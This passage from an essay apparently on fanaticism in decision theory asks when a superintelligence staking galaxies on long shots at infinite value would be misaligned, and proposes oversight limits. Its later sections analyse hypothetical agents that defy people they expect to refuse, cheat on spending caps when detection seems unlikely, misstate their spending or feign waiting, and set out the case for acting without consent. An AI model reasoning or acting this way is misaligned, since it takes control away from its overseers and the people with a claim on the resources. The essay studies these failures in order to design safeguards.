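Discounting small probabilities can also make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a scheme has a 10^-9 chance of success but can go ahead only if an experiment with a 1 in 100 chance succeeds first. The combined chance today is 10^-11, which is small enough for the agent to ignore, so it promises the galaxies to people. If the experiment then succeeds, the agent wants every galaxy back. Someone who understood this kind of inconsistency could offer the agent a series of trades that was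 sure to leave it worse off. Kosonen considers this perhaps one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting.

Small risks can also add up across people. In Kosonen's example, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air over a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. The shot therefore seems better for each of them, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

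An agent might instead ignore whatever it knows won't happen. But it can lose that knowledge when it gets new evidence. If you know that you won't guess all seven lottery numbers, and then learn that you guessed five correctly, you no longer know that you won't guess all seven. Kosonen shows that a person who reasons this way can also end up paying for something they could have had for free.

### A rule that always ignores small shifts

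Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that ignores small shifts at every level of probability. It ranks one gamble above another if the first does better almost everywhere when their outcomes are lined up from worst to best. But an agent that follows this rule can have circular preferences.

Suppose there are 10 billion equally likely states of the world, and the agent has 10 billion and one units of good in each. It can make 10 billion trades, one after another. Each trade adds one unit in every state and then removes 10 billion and one units from a single state, a different one each time. Each trade has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of making things worse, so the agent accepts it. After all the trades, the agent has one unit less in every state than it started with.

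Tarsney proves that any rule that always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability leads to circular preferences. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better and that a surely better outcome is preferable. A circle of 10 billion trades would be hard to exploit, but Tarsney still considers it a serious drawback.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

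Tarsney had earlier explored a much weaker rule, under which an agent must reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. In the worked case, diverting nothing gives the best chance of at least 10^40 lives, and diverting everything gives the best chance of more than that. Every plan in between also gives a better chance than each of its rivals of reaching some level of value, so the agent may divert any share.

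The rule is too permissive when the agent has no uncertainty about the rest of the universe. It would allow someone to turn down a 99% chance of saving a million people in order to save one for certain. The rule is more demanding when the agent is very uncertain about the rest of the universe. According to Kosonen, the rule then requires many ordinary good bets but requires long shots much less readily, so an agent may often refuse Pascal's mugger. Even so, wide enough uncertainty can make some long shots compulsory.

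### A repair that keeps expected value

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the agent can't avoid these problems just by ruling out infinite outcomes. The argument starts from three claims that many aggregative theories accept: a life counts the same whenever it happens, the value of lives adds up, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

We have no specific evidence about what happens after some point in the very distant future. By then, life may have spread into clusters that cosmic expansion has pulled so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. If each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, a very large future is not very improbable. In Wilkinson's simplified version, which he calls the Aquila game, a future a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely. The future's value might also be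 negative, if most of those lives are miserable. The good outcomes then have infinite expected value and the bad ones have infinitely negative expected value, so the overall expected value is undefined, even though every possible outcome has finite value.

If we give this model any positive probability, the expected value of every option is undefined. Saving a child's life is then no better than doing nothing, and two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are not equally good. Unlimited growth would violate Sandberg and Manheim's ceiling on value, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know that such growth is impossible.

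Attitudes to risk could solve the problem, because a utility function that flattens enough in both directions makes the sums converge. Wilkinson calls this a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk but thinks it unnecessary. Wilkinson instead proposes an extension of expected value called Invariant Value Theory*. To compare two options, the agent lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and subtracts one option's value from the other's at each rank. It adds up the differences, leaving out an equal sliver of probability at each end, and checks what the total approaches as the slivers shrink to nothing. If one option saves an extra life in every outcome, the difference is one life at each rank, so that option is better.

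This repair violates Independence, another von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse their ranking. It also depends on working outwards from the middle at equal speed in both directions, which may seem arbitrary. Wilkinson argues that only this order gives the right value to every symmetrical gamble.

The most important consequence for the agent's plan is that if the Aquila game leans toward good outcomes, any increase in the chance of playing it is better than any finite sure gain. Wilkinson calls this perhaps counterintuitive. If success in the worked case led to such a game instead of endless lives, every possible outcome would be finite, but the agent would still divert all 4 billion galaxies, because each one raises the chance of success a little. Wilkinson suspects that any faithful extension of expected value has the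 same result. He also allows that more complicated models of the future might defeat his theory, which would revive the argument for risk sensitivity.

### What the absurd verdict counts against

Someone who finds full diversion absurd could blame the decision rule, the additive theory of value, or their own intuitions about tiny chances. The experiment with jurors suggests that those intuitions are unreliable. But many people would refuse the first round of the 51% bet because it risks everything. No single round involves tiny chances, so misjudging them can't explain that refusal. The contradictions Christiano found don't depend on these intuitions, but they do depend on Dominance, which a committed fanatic might give up.

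The additive theory seems less at fault than the decision rule. Its ranking of finite worlds is consistent, and problems arise only when an agent has to choose between uncertain ones. An agent with bounded utility can still agree that 10^40 + 1 good lives are better than 10^40. But the theory and the decision rule can't be separated completely. Kosonen notes that utilitarians often defend adding up well-being by appealing to the principle that whatever is better for everyone in prospect is better overall. An agent with bounded utility violates that principle, so bounding utility weakens one of the main reasons for adding up well-being.

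The main mistake is therefore treating unbounded expected value as a complete rule for choosing. The standard axioms exclude it, and with open-ended beliefs it often can't rank the agent's options. However, this doesn't prove that the agent should keep the 10^40 people alive. Expected value is consistent for gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^60 lives, and Wilkinson's repair also leads to full diversion. The objections undermine the agent's claim that rationality requires its plan, but the plan could still be reasonable.

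Tarsney's recommendation fits this result. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, so that an agent may have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot. It can avoid circles by treating each choice as a commitment. In the series of 10 billion trades, it could accept all but the last, which its earlier choices would forbid. Such an agent could keep all 4 billion galaxies for people without any mistake in reasoning, but it could also divert them all.

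## When such spending counts as misalignment

If sound reasoning can lead an agent to divert either every galaxy or none, a reviewer can't decide whether to approve its plan by checking its logic alone. The reviewer also has to ask whether the plan goes against the people the agent acts for. It helps to know first how likely a superintelligence is to propose such a plan.

### Would a superintelligence be fanatical?

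*Fanaticism in AI* contains the most direct argument that it would. The post came out of a 2021 fellowship at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, and its author, a Berkeley philosophy student who signs as Jake, argues as follows:

1. An agent that follows instrumental rationality will be fanatical.
2. Superintelligences will follow instrumental rationality.
3. Therefore, superintelligences will be fanatical.

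Instrumental rationality here means maximizing expected utility. Jake supports premise 2 by citing Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and by pointing to the role of means-ends reasoning in machine learning. Jake also expects AI systems to be fanatical more often than humans, because they will know probabilities more accurately. They may know them more accurately for lotteries and diseases, but there is no track record of attempts to leave a simulation, and a more accurate estimate could just as easily be lower.

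Premise 1 is the weak point. Jake says that maximizing expected utility leads to fanaticism "given the right conditions", and the main condition is that utility is unbounded. But an agent can also maximize a bounded utility function, so a rational agent need not have unbounded utility. A commenter suggested instead that superintelligences will probably either have bounded utility functions or be fanatical. Jake agreed that this could happen but still expected fanaticism more often than not, and admitted that this was only a hunch. Jake objects that any particular bound seems arbitrary, though people might be able to observe an agent and impose one when necessary.

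Even the commenter's version doesn't predict much about the worked case, because the outcome depends on details of how people build the agent. A bounded agent diverts every galaxy if 2 × 10^52 lives would give it half its maximum utility, and an agent with incomplete preferences is neither bounded nor fanatical.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists an AI's decision theory among the design choices that a project should be able to justify, along with the AI's goals, how it forms beliefs, and whether humans review its plans. Bostrom thinks a flawed decision theory might cause an existential catastrophe, and mentions tiny chances of infinite or extremely large payoffs as cases where the choice of theory could matter. Researchers discovered many of the problems with popular decision theories only recently, so there may be more to find.

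One response is to tell the AI to use whatever decision theory people would choose after long thought. But the AI needs a rule to follow while it works out what that theory is, and in the meantime it might do something irreversible, such as rewriting itself to use a flawed theory permanently. Bostrom tentatively suggests a simple interim rule that would disregard exotic possibilities, including some that might turn out to matter, until a more sophisticated rule replaces it. An agent with this rule would ignore long shots at first but might pursue them after the replacement. Bostrom calls it an open question whether this could work.

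### How language models choose between sure things and gambles

Language models are poor stand-ins for a superintelligence, but researchers can test them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game for dollars, with 30 runs per model. The typical bid was finite for 26 models, and the median was $10. People also tend to bid low, so the models look sensibly cautious.

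The caution mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the game after 20 flips, which makes the expected payoff $21. This limit can only make the game worse for the player, so a cautious player should bid the same or less. But 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected payoff, which they could now compute, and these bids were about twice the earlier median. The low bids in the original game may therefore have been a learned answer to a famous puzzle.

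In another version, the researchers told the models that they had $100 or $10,000. Thirteen of the 28 then bid nearly all of it, which is the closest these experiments come to full diversion. Asking the models to imagine being human helped a little, raising the number of humanlike response patterns across all the variations from 13 to 27 out of 112.

Expected value also guides most models in simpler bets. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a sure option and a gamble with even odds.

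| Model | Chose the gamble when it had the higher expected value | When it had the lower | When they were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

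All but GPT-4o mini preferred the sure option when both had equal expected value. An earlier experiment, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), found the same preference in OpenAI's 4o and o3, which always took the risk-free option when expected values tied and they had to pick one. This preference wouldn't protect anyone in the worked case, because it only breaks ties, and an agent that expects 10^60 lives from success wouldn't consider the options tied.

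*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of human subjects and found that the models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational ones. Results from an ordinary chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to the choices of a system trained to reason at length.

None of these experiments offers an infinite prize. Even in the St Petersburg game, every prize is finite, and the models were bidding imaginary dollars. The experiments don't show what a model would do if it controlled real resources and believed a scheme could create endless lives.

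Models' stated choices may also be a poor guide to how they act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers had models choose between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from dying, and ranked the outcomes from those choices. They then offered these outcomes as rewards for succeeding at a task, and found a gap between the models' rankings and their behavior.

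### Can training change the attitude?

Developers can influence a model's attitude to risk. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value extra resources less and less as they gain more. Their running example is an AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

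Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train risk aversion into four open models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to act as if it always had the description in front of it. The tests included astronomical amounts of money, computing time and lives saved. In the two Gemma models, risk aversion carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives, which are what an aggregative agent cares about.

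The comparison models, which had learned from worked answers to similar questions, often put the whole budget on the gamble when the researchers removed the menu of options and let them divide the money freely. An attitude to risk that holds only in a familiar format would be little use in a superintelligence facing a choice nobody has posed before. In a forum discussion of the proposal, *Risk-averse AIs*, one reader said they would be surprised if current techniques could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse. A defender was also unsure, and claimed only that the chance of success is high enough to justify trying.

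### Four questions about the plan

Even a good prediction of what an agent will do doesn't settle whether its conduct is misaligned. Jake thinks that fanatical verdicts could be good or bad depending on the situation, and the same plan to divert every galaxy could come from a faulty machine or a faithful one. A reviewer can ask four questions to tell them apart:

1. Would the people the agent acts for endorse the plan on reflection?
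2. Does the agent's probability rest on evidence, or on an error that a heavy search has selected?
3. Does the agent hold off irreversible steps and accept correction?
4. Do others with a claim on the resources consent?

For people to endorse an agent's spending, it has to fit their attitude to risk as well as their values. An agent may agree with its people that more good lives are better, and still betray them by staking all their resources on a long shot when they would have kept most of what they had. The commenter under *Why I'm a fanatic* who favored a fanatical AI did so because most people would almost certainly never choose such a plan, and so conceded that it lacks their endorsement.

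People could change their minds on reflection, as Wilkinson's case for fanaticism is meant to make them do. But if the agent supplies all the arguments, their approval may only show how persuasive the agent is. Their approval counts for more if they have heard the best objections from someone else and understand that the plan will almost certainly leave the universe empty.

### Probabilities that a search has inflated

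The worked case assumes that one in a trillion is the agent's honest best estimate of the scheme's chances. An honest estimate can still be far too high if the agent chose the scheme by searching through many for the most promising one, because the search tends to pick the scheme whose chances the agent has most overestimated.

Suppose the agent considers a million schemes, each with a true chance of 1 in 10^17. Its estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The highest estimate will then be about 70,000 times too high, or roughly 7 in 10^13. This is close to the figure in the worked case, even though no scheme is better than any other and the agent was honest throughout.

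An agent that compares many long shots tends to choose one it has overestimated. A well-designed agent would correct for this by lowering its most surprising estimates toward what it believed about such schemes in general. A reviewer can ask how many schemes the agent considered, and what observation would have lowered its estimate. Endless computation does fairly well on the second question because it depends on how dark energy behaves, which astronomers can partly measure. A search for an exit from a simulation does badly, since a failed search looks the same whether or not there is an exit.

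If the agent gives infinite value lexical priority, correcting its probability estimate won't stop it from spending the galaxies, because any positive probability is enough. The correction still matters to the agent, which could otherwise spend everything on the wrong scheme. If the agent would keep the same plan even after the scheme's estimated chance of success fell 100,000-fold, a reviewer can infer that it is relying far more on its decision rule than on its evidence about the scheme.

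An agent can also make the opposite error. Bostrom's book describes an AI whose starting beliefs give zero probability to an infinite universe, so no astronomical evidence can change its mind. It would never divert a galaxy to endless computation, but only because it can't learn that the universe might be infinite.

### Waiting and accepting correction

Some steps in the plan are easy to undo. If the agent shuts down stars and stores their fuel, people can still use the fuel later, but they can't use a galaxy's matter once the agent has turned it into black holes in the hope of making new universes. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, for example by delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. An agent that collects resources under a temporary arrangement and leaves the final decision for later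 has not yet prevented people from using those resources for something else.

Waiting puts more distant galaxies out of reach, but under the worked case's square-root curve this lowers the chance of success only slightly. A million years of study that let 0.1% of the galaxies slip away would lower the greatest possible chance of success by just 0.05% of its value. If the study is likely to improve the scheme by more than that, even an agent that cares about nothing but endless lives should wait. An agent that wants to begin at once should therefore explain why to the reviewer.

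The agent might defy people because it expects them to stop it. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that people will permanently refuse permission if it lets them decide. Deferring to them then cuts its chance of producing endless lives from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10^14. If it gives infinite value priority, it will defy them whenever it thinks they have less than a 99% chance of stopping it.

The agent might defer if it took people's refusal as evidence that its plan was bad. This works if the agent is unsure what it should value and thinks people know something it doesn't, but not if it is sure of its values and regards the refusal as a mistake. Willingness to wait is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than willingness to accept a refusal, and a reviewer should test for both.

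### Other people's claims

An agent can satisfy the people it acts for and still wrong everyone else. If a company's owners approve of their superintelligence spending every reachable galaxy on a long shot at infinite value, it is aligned with them. But the galaxies don't belong to them, and the other people who might have lived there never agreed to the gamble.

Agreement would be hard to reach because people disagree about how valuable the hoped-for outcome is. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, compare how different moral views judge futures that contain a lot of suffering. They note that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical numbers of suffering people if that were unavoidable in creating even more happy ones. Other views imply that nothing can make up for torture, or that making existing people happy matters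 more than creating happy people.

Someone with the last of these views would see little point in creating endless new lives. They also wouldn't mourn most of the 10^40 lives in the worked case, since almost none of those people exist yet. But they would object that full diversion takes everything from people who already exist.

Sotala and Gloor recommend that people focused on preventing extinction and people focused on preventing suffering look for actions both can support instead of risking a conflict. The same advice applies to the agent's plan. Early research into infinite value takes few resources and could help people with many different values, whereas spending the last galaxy suits only those who rank infinite value above everything else.

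An aggregative agent may value consent only when it leads to more good lives, so people have reason to ask about consent separately and not assume the agent's total includes it.

### Four agents with the same plan

The four questions give different answers for different agents, and so does a comparison of what people stand to lose.

| Agent | Where it is likely to fail | Finite future | Chance of endless good lives |
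|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer with unbounded goals | Endorsement, correction, consent | Lost | Lost |
| Faithful total utilitarian | Consent, and endorsement unless its people share its theory and its decision rule | Lost | 1 in 10^12 |
| Agent serving people whose wants can be satisfied | Nowhere, if it meets their wants first | Kept | Zero, or almost 1 in 10^12 if it spends the surplus on long shots |
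| Agent that is right about infinite value but acts alone | Correction, consent | Lost | 1 in 10^12 if nobody stops it |

A paperclip maximizer is the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal. If its goal is unbounded, it may spend the galaxies on a chance of endless paperclips. Its probability estimates might be excellent, but nobody wants endless paperclips. Sotala and Gloor use the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI rules by values that all of today's humans would consider worthless. A bounded paperclip maximizer that filled the galaxies with ordinary paperclips would be just as bad for people, so fanaticism is not what makes this agent misaligned.

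Fanaticism changes how much an agent must be offered to cooperate. In Forethought's example, an AI that values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe will cooperate only in exchange for more than half of the universe. Suppose the AI instead wants only the best chance of endless paperclips, and the worked case's curve applies. A guaranteed quarter of the galaxies gives it half the maximum chance, which is as good to it as a 50% chance of getting them all. It would therefore cooperate for slightly more than a quarter, though a billion galaxies is still an absurd amount to give it.

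A faithful total utilitarian agent does exactly what its theory and decision rule require. Its plan to stake everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite value is aligned if it acts for convinced total utilitarians who would do the same, but probably not if it acts for humanity in general.

*Superintelligence* gives a related example, in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true and an AI acts on it by turning the accessible universe into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not efficient at this, so everyone probably dies. Bostrom would prefer an AI that used almost all of the accessible universe for pleasure but set aside the Milky Way for humanity, and he admits that this means not always putting morality first.

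In the worked case, setting aside one galaxy would support 2.5 × 10^30 good lives and reduce the chance of endless lives by about 1 in 10^22. An agent that gives infinite value lexical priority would refuse to set it aside, and so would one that expected more than 2 × 10^52 lives from success. People could test whether a utilitarian agent gives any independent weight to their survival by asking it for that galaxy.

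An agent can stay aligned more easily if the people it serves have wants that can be satisfied. Suppose 1% of the galaxies is enough to give them everything they want. If the agent keeps that 1% for them and diverts the rest, its chance of producing endless lives is only half a percent lower than if it diverted everything. The people lose nothing they care about, and the plan is aligned as long as nobody else has a claim on the surplus. If the agent takes their 1% too, it is no longer serving them.

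These people might also prefer to leave the surplus alone. An aggregative agent would think they were wasting almost all the value of the future, but this is a loss only under a theory they don't hold. The case is harder if they also want to live forever. No finite share of the galaxies can satisfy that, so they would have to decide for themselves how much of a long and good life to risk for a tiny chance of an endless one.

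The hardest case to judge is an agent that is right about infinite value but acts alone. If spending all resources on long shots really is the best plan, and people would agree after enough reflection, then they would endorse the agent's ends. They may still not endorse its taking the galaxies without asking. Misalignment includes using means that people would reject, so the agent can be misaligned even though it is right.

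The agent's best defense for acting without people's agreement is that they might never agree. If they refused for good, they would mistakenly give up the chance of endless lives, and the agent would have contributed by waiting. Anyone who accepts the agent's values should take this argument seriously.

From the outside, an agent that is right to spend galaxies on a long shot at infinite value looks the same as one that has inflated its probabilities or adopted a bad decision rule. Suppose that only one in a thousand agents that decide to do this is right, with a 1 in 10^12 chance of success, and that the others have no chance. If people let every such agent act alone, the galaxies go to schemes with an average chance of 1 in 10^15. The agent that is right can't set itself apart by being more confident, because the mistaken agents can be just as confident. It can show people its evidence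 and wait for their decision, and it loses little by doing so unless they say no.

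## Setting limits on such spending

People can limit an agent's spending even if they can't tell whether it is right about infinite value. A bounded utility function or probability discounting would do this by changing the agent's decision rule. The limits below keep that rule or combine it with others, and some fail against an agent that ranks infinite value above everything else. The limit that sacrifices the least is to make the agent study the question before it does anything permanent.

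### Studying first

The number of galaxies an agent loses by delaying to study depends on how fast they drift out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could ever affect holds about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, if the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. An agent would have to travel at light speed to reach all of it. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so the 4 billion galaxies in the worked case are about what an agent could reach at 58% of light speed. The proportion lost each year is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of light speed, so this agent would lose about one galaxy for every 15 months of delay.

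| Delay | Galaxies lost | Good lives lost | Fall in the best chance of endless lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 800,000 (0.02%) | 2 × 10^36 | 0.01% |
| 100 million years | 80 million (2%) | 2 × 10^38 | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 800 million (20%) | 2 × 10^39 | 11% |
| 10 billion years | 3.2 billion (80%) | 8 × 10^39 | 55% |

The last column uses the worked case's square-root curve. Taking a million years to study the question loses almost nothing on either view, and the loss is a fifth of what the example in the last section assumed. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilization achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. An agent that insists it can't spare a thousand years is protecting about 800 galaxies, so an overseer should look for another reason for the hurry, such as fear of a refusal.

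Letting the stars shine in the meantime also uses up little of their mass. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. An agent that could use black holes this way would have no urgent need to shut the stars down.

These losses assume that dark energy stays constant. If it instead faded until matter dominated again, no galaxy would be out of reach forever. That is also one of the futures in which Dyson's scheme passes the temperature test, so an agent betting on it has especially little reason to rush.

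The larger expected loss from waiting comes from the risk of catastrophe. If each year of delay brings a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that ends the whole project, the expected loss is 5,000 times that from the lost galaxies. Settling many galaxies early would reduce the risk, because a disaster in one place would spare the others. It would also stop the losses from cosmic expansion.

But settlement is hard to undo. A ship that travels far enough can never send a report home, because space expands too fast for the signal to return. Ord's geometry implies that ships travelling at 58% of light speed could report back from only about a quarter of the 4 billion galaxies they could reach. An overseer would have to build any limits into the ships before they left, and would never learn whether the ships in the other three-quarters obeyed them.

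If the agent is only pretending to wait, its preparations should show it. Building machines that are useful only for making universes would suggest it has already decided, whereas collecting fuel is compatible with any decision. An overseer can list the irreversible steps in advance, including unapproved launches beyond reporting distance, and treat any of them as a breach.

### A cap on the share

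People may still distrust the study's conclusion when it ends. A cap lets the agent act on that conclusion with only a fixed share of the galaxies. In the worked case, the agent gives up 10^38 good lives under a 1% cap and leaves the other 99% of the galaxies protected, which is a very small loss to someone who cares only about finite goods. It gets a 1 in 10^13 chance of producing endless lives. That is 10% of the best chance it could achieve, so the cap is a large loss to someone who gives infinite value priority.

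That 10% comes entirely from the assumed square-root curve. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-authored with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives a reason to expect some kind of diminishing returns, because a civilization would try the most likely routes to infinite value first. But he adds that on some ways of representing infinite value, an agent would want to produce as much of it as possible, and then returns might not diminish. A 1% cap could keep almost any fraction of the best result, depending on which assumption is right.

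| How results depend on spending | Share of the best result that a 1% cap keeps |
|---|---|
| Chance levels off before 1% | 100% |
| Chance follows the square-root curve | 10% |
| Chance rises in proportion to spending | 1% |
| Chance follows the square-root curve, and the size of the infinite prize rises in proportion to spending | 0.1% |
| Scheme needs at least 2% to work at all | 0 |

With a finite prize, the 1% cap sometimes makes no difference. If success would bring 10^51 lives, the best diversion is only 0.25%, which is below the cap. An agent that diverted the full 1% would do no better on average than one that diverted nothing, so the agent shouldn't have to use its whole allowance. If success would bring 10^52 lives, the best diversion is 25%, and the cap keeps 36% of the expected gain from diverting that much.

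On the square-root curve, cutting the cap a hundredfold reduces the chance of success only tenfold, but it also gives the agent more reason to cheat. Suppose the agent gives infinite value lexical priority, and breaking the cap would get it either every galaxy or none. Under a 1% cap, it will cheat if it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of getting away with it. A 0.01% cap lowers that threshold to 1%. A 25% cap raises it to 50%, but gives up 2.5 × 10^39 lives. Caps therefore work best for agents that accept them as part of their goals, and an overseer who has to enforce a cap from outside may do better with a looser one.

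A cap can also fail because of how the agent counts its spending. The agent might classify its energy reserve as a safety measure, or count its search for a way out of a simulation as basic science. It might also treat the 1% as renewable and take 1% of whatever remained every million years, which would divert 63% of the galaxies after 100 million years. The cap should therefore cover everything the agent has ever taken, including stored but unused fuel. If the agent reports steady spending while the share of galaxies open to people falls, its accounts are wrong.

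### Votes and bargains between moral views

Any cap reflects somebody's opinion about how much infinite value matters. A designer might instead have the agent weigh several moral views by how much credence each deserves or how many people hold it.

The best-known method for making decisions under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each moral view's score for an option is multiplied by the agent's credence in that view, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Szabo, Such and colleagues prove in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) that, under this method, a view with an arbitrarily small credence can settle the decision if it assigns high enough stakes.

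In one example, a firefighting robot must choose between a room with a collapsed person and a room with a 50% chance of containing four people. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian view, which scores the first room −2 and the second −1. It has 1% credence in a view that imposes a strict duty to save the person in plain danger, which scores the first room −1,000 and the second −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are about −12 for the first room and −101 for the second, so the robot goes to the collapsed person, even though it has only 1% credence in the view that favors this choice.

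Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first trims the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a fixed amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a 10% trim, the robot discards the strict duty and goes to the room that may contain four people. The second picks the option with the highest median score, so a view with less than half the credence cannot dominate the choice by assigning extreme scores.

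Both rules can still switch abruptly between extremes. Suppose one view gives enormous scores to any extra chance of endless lives, and every other view favors keeping people alive. With a 10% trim, the first view has no influence at 10% credence but could divert every galaxy to pursuing that chance at 11%. Under the median rule, it has no influence at 49% and total control at 51%. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring every minority view may be a serious drawback, and suggest that a moderate trim is probably best.

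Putting the views on the same scale gives a more gradual result. Suppose each view scores its favorite plan 1 and its least favorite 0. The finite view then gives a diversion of x a score of 1 − x, and the infinite view gives it √x. If the agent has credence c in the infinite view, the highest average score comes at

√x = c / (2(1 − c)).

At 10% credence, the agent diverts 0.3% of the galaxies, or about 12 million. At 50% it diverts a quarter, and at two-thirds or more it diverts everything. Moderate credences therefore split the galaxies between the two views, but the split depends on the scale used to compare them. MacAskill objects to setting the scale by the best and worst possible futures, because the weight of a view then depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought.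 If the scale were set this way, someone comparing choices of a fixed size would have had to cut the weight of unbounded views to less than a billionth of what it had been, which MacAskill finds absurd.

People with different views can also bargain. In MacAskill's most hopeful example, one group has values that saturate, meaning that more resources eventually add almost nothing, while total utilitarians always value having more. The first group might be content with a flourishing Milky Way and total utilitarians could have every other galaxy, so each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

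A bargain of this kind would work well between an agent that seeks endless lives and people with wants that limited resources can satisfy. It would do nothing for the 10^40 people who might have lived unless someone represented them in the bargaining. A group that wants as many finite lives as possible has much less to offer the agent, since both want the same galaxies. MacAskill expects little gain from trade between two views on which value grows in proportion to resources, unless one use of resources can satisfy both. The worked case assumes that diverted galaxies support nobody, but if the computers that searched for infinite value could also run good lives, both sides would have something to gain.

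They could also make the division depend on evidence. Holders of the infinite view might accept a small share if dark energy turned out to be constant and a larger one if it kept weakening, because endless computation is much less promising in the first case. They would lose little by this in the futures where they expected to fail anyway.

The main danger of bargaining is threats. Someone could extort galaxies from a group that hates suffering by threatening to create suffering. MacAskill calculates that if bad things matter 100 times as much as good ones, a future in which people spend 1% of resources on carrying out the worst threats is worse than nothing. An agent that fears infinite harm is especially easy to extort, since it would give up any finite amount to make an infinite threat slightly less likely. A bargain is failing if parties get more because of what they could destroy. If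 the agent sets the credences used in a vote, the vote is failing when the agent's favorite view keeps gaining credence without new arguments.

### Several goals in one agent

If people can't agree on what a superintelligence should value, or fear that they will specify it wrongly, they could build several goals into the agent. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, compares this to giving an AI a mixture of starting beliefs so that no single mistake stops it from ever learning an important truth. When a goal can be satisfied and the agent has billions of galaxies, giving that goal some weight may matter more than excluding other goals.

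One of Bostrom's formulas, leaving out a tiny term, is

U = U1 × (1 + γ × U2).

U1 is the main goal and may have no upper limit. U2 is a second goal that runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets its weight. In the worked case, suppose that U1 is proportional to the chance of endless lives, and that U2 measures how well the agent meets people's wants, reaching 1 if they keep 1% of the galaxies. If γ is 0.1, meeting those wants raises the agent's utility by 10%. The agent would give up as much as 17% of its galaxies, or nearly 700 million, to get that increase. People need only 40 million, so even a small weight is enough to protect them.

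This works only if endless lives have a value that can increase by 10%. A large finite value or a surreal number can, but in ordinary arithmetic 1.1 times infinity is still infinity. An agent that follows Bostrom's extended decision rule would use people's wants only as a tiebreaker and take their galaxies too. The designer would have to check how the agent handles infinity before relying on the formula.

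The formula also does little for the finite future. As with the satisfiable wants in the last section, the agent gives up only half a percent of its best chance at infinite value, while about 9.9 × 10^39 possible lives never happen. To protect more of the finite future, the designer could add the number of finite lives as a separate goal. If both goals are scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, the agent diverts a quarter of its resources, as it does under the 50% vote.

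Bostrom thinks the case for mixing goals is weaker when more resources always produce more value, but that some case remains. He imagines that the value of the world depends on how many duck-like things it contains, and that nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless universe. An AI that values both could build things that walk and quack, and achieve nearly the maximum whichever meaning is right. (Bostrom adds that they probably wouldn't be ducks.)

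A satisfiable goal can also be harder to satisfy than it looks. MacAskill considers views on which good and bad things each have a ceiling, and a happy society around a single star already reaches more than half of the ceiling on good. If bad things count symmetrically, one star's worth of them among 10^22 stars cancels more than half of the achievable value. An agent with this goal would already have nearly all the good it could get, and would spend heavily on removing the last traces of bad.

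An overseer should therefore watch what the agent does after it reports that people have what they want. If its spending on their behalf keeps rising, the goal isn't satisfied. If the spending is suspiciously low, the agent may have found an easy way to score well on its measure of people's wants without meeting them. Bostrom also warns against including any goal that might be evil. Such a goal could do much more damage than a harmless extra one, which would only dilute the value of the future.

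### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

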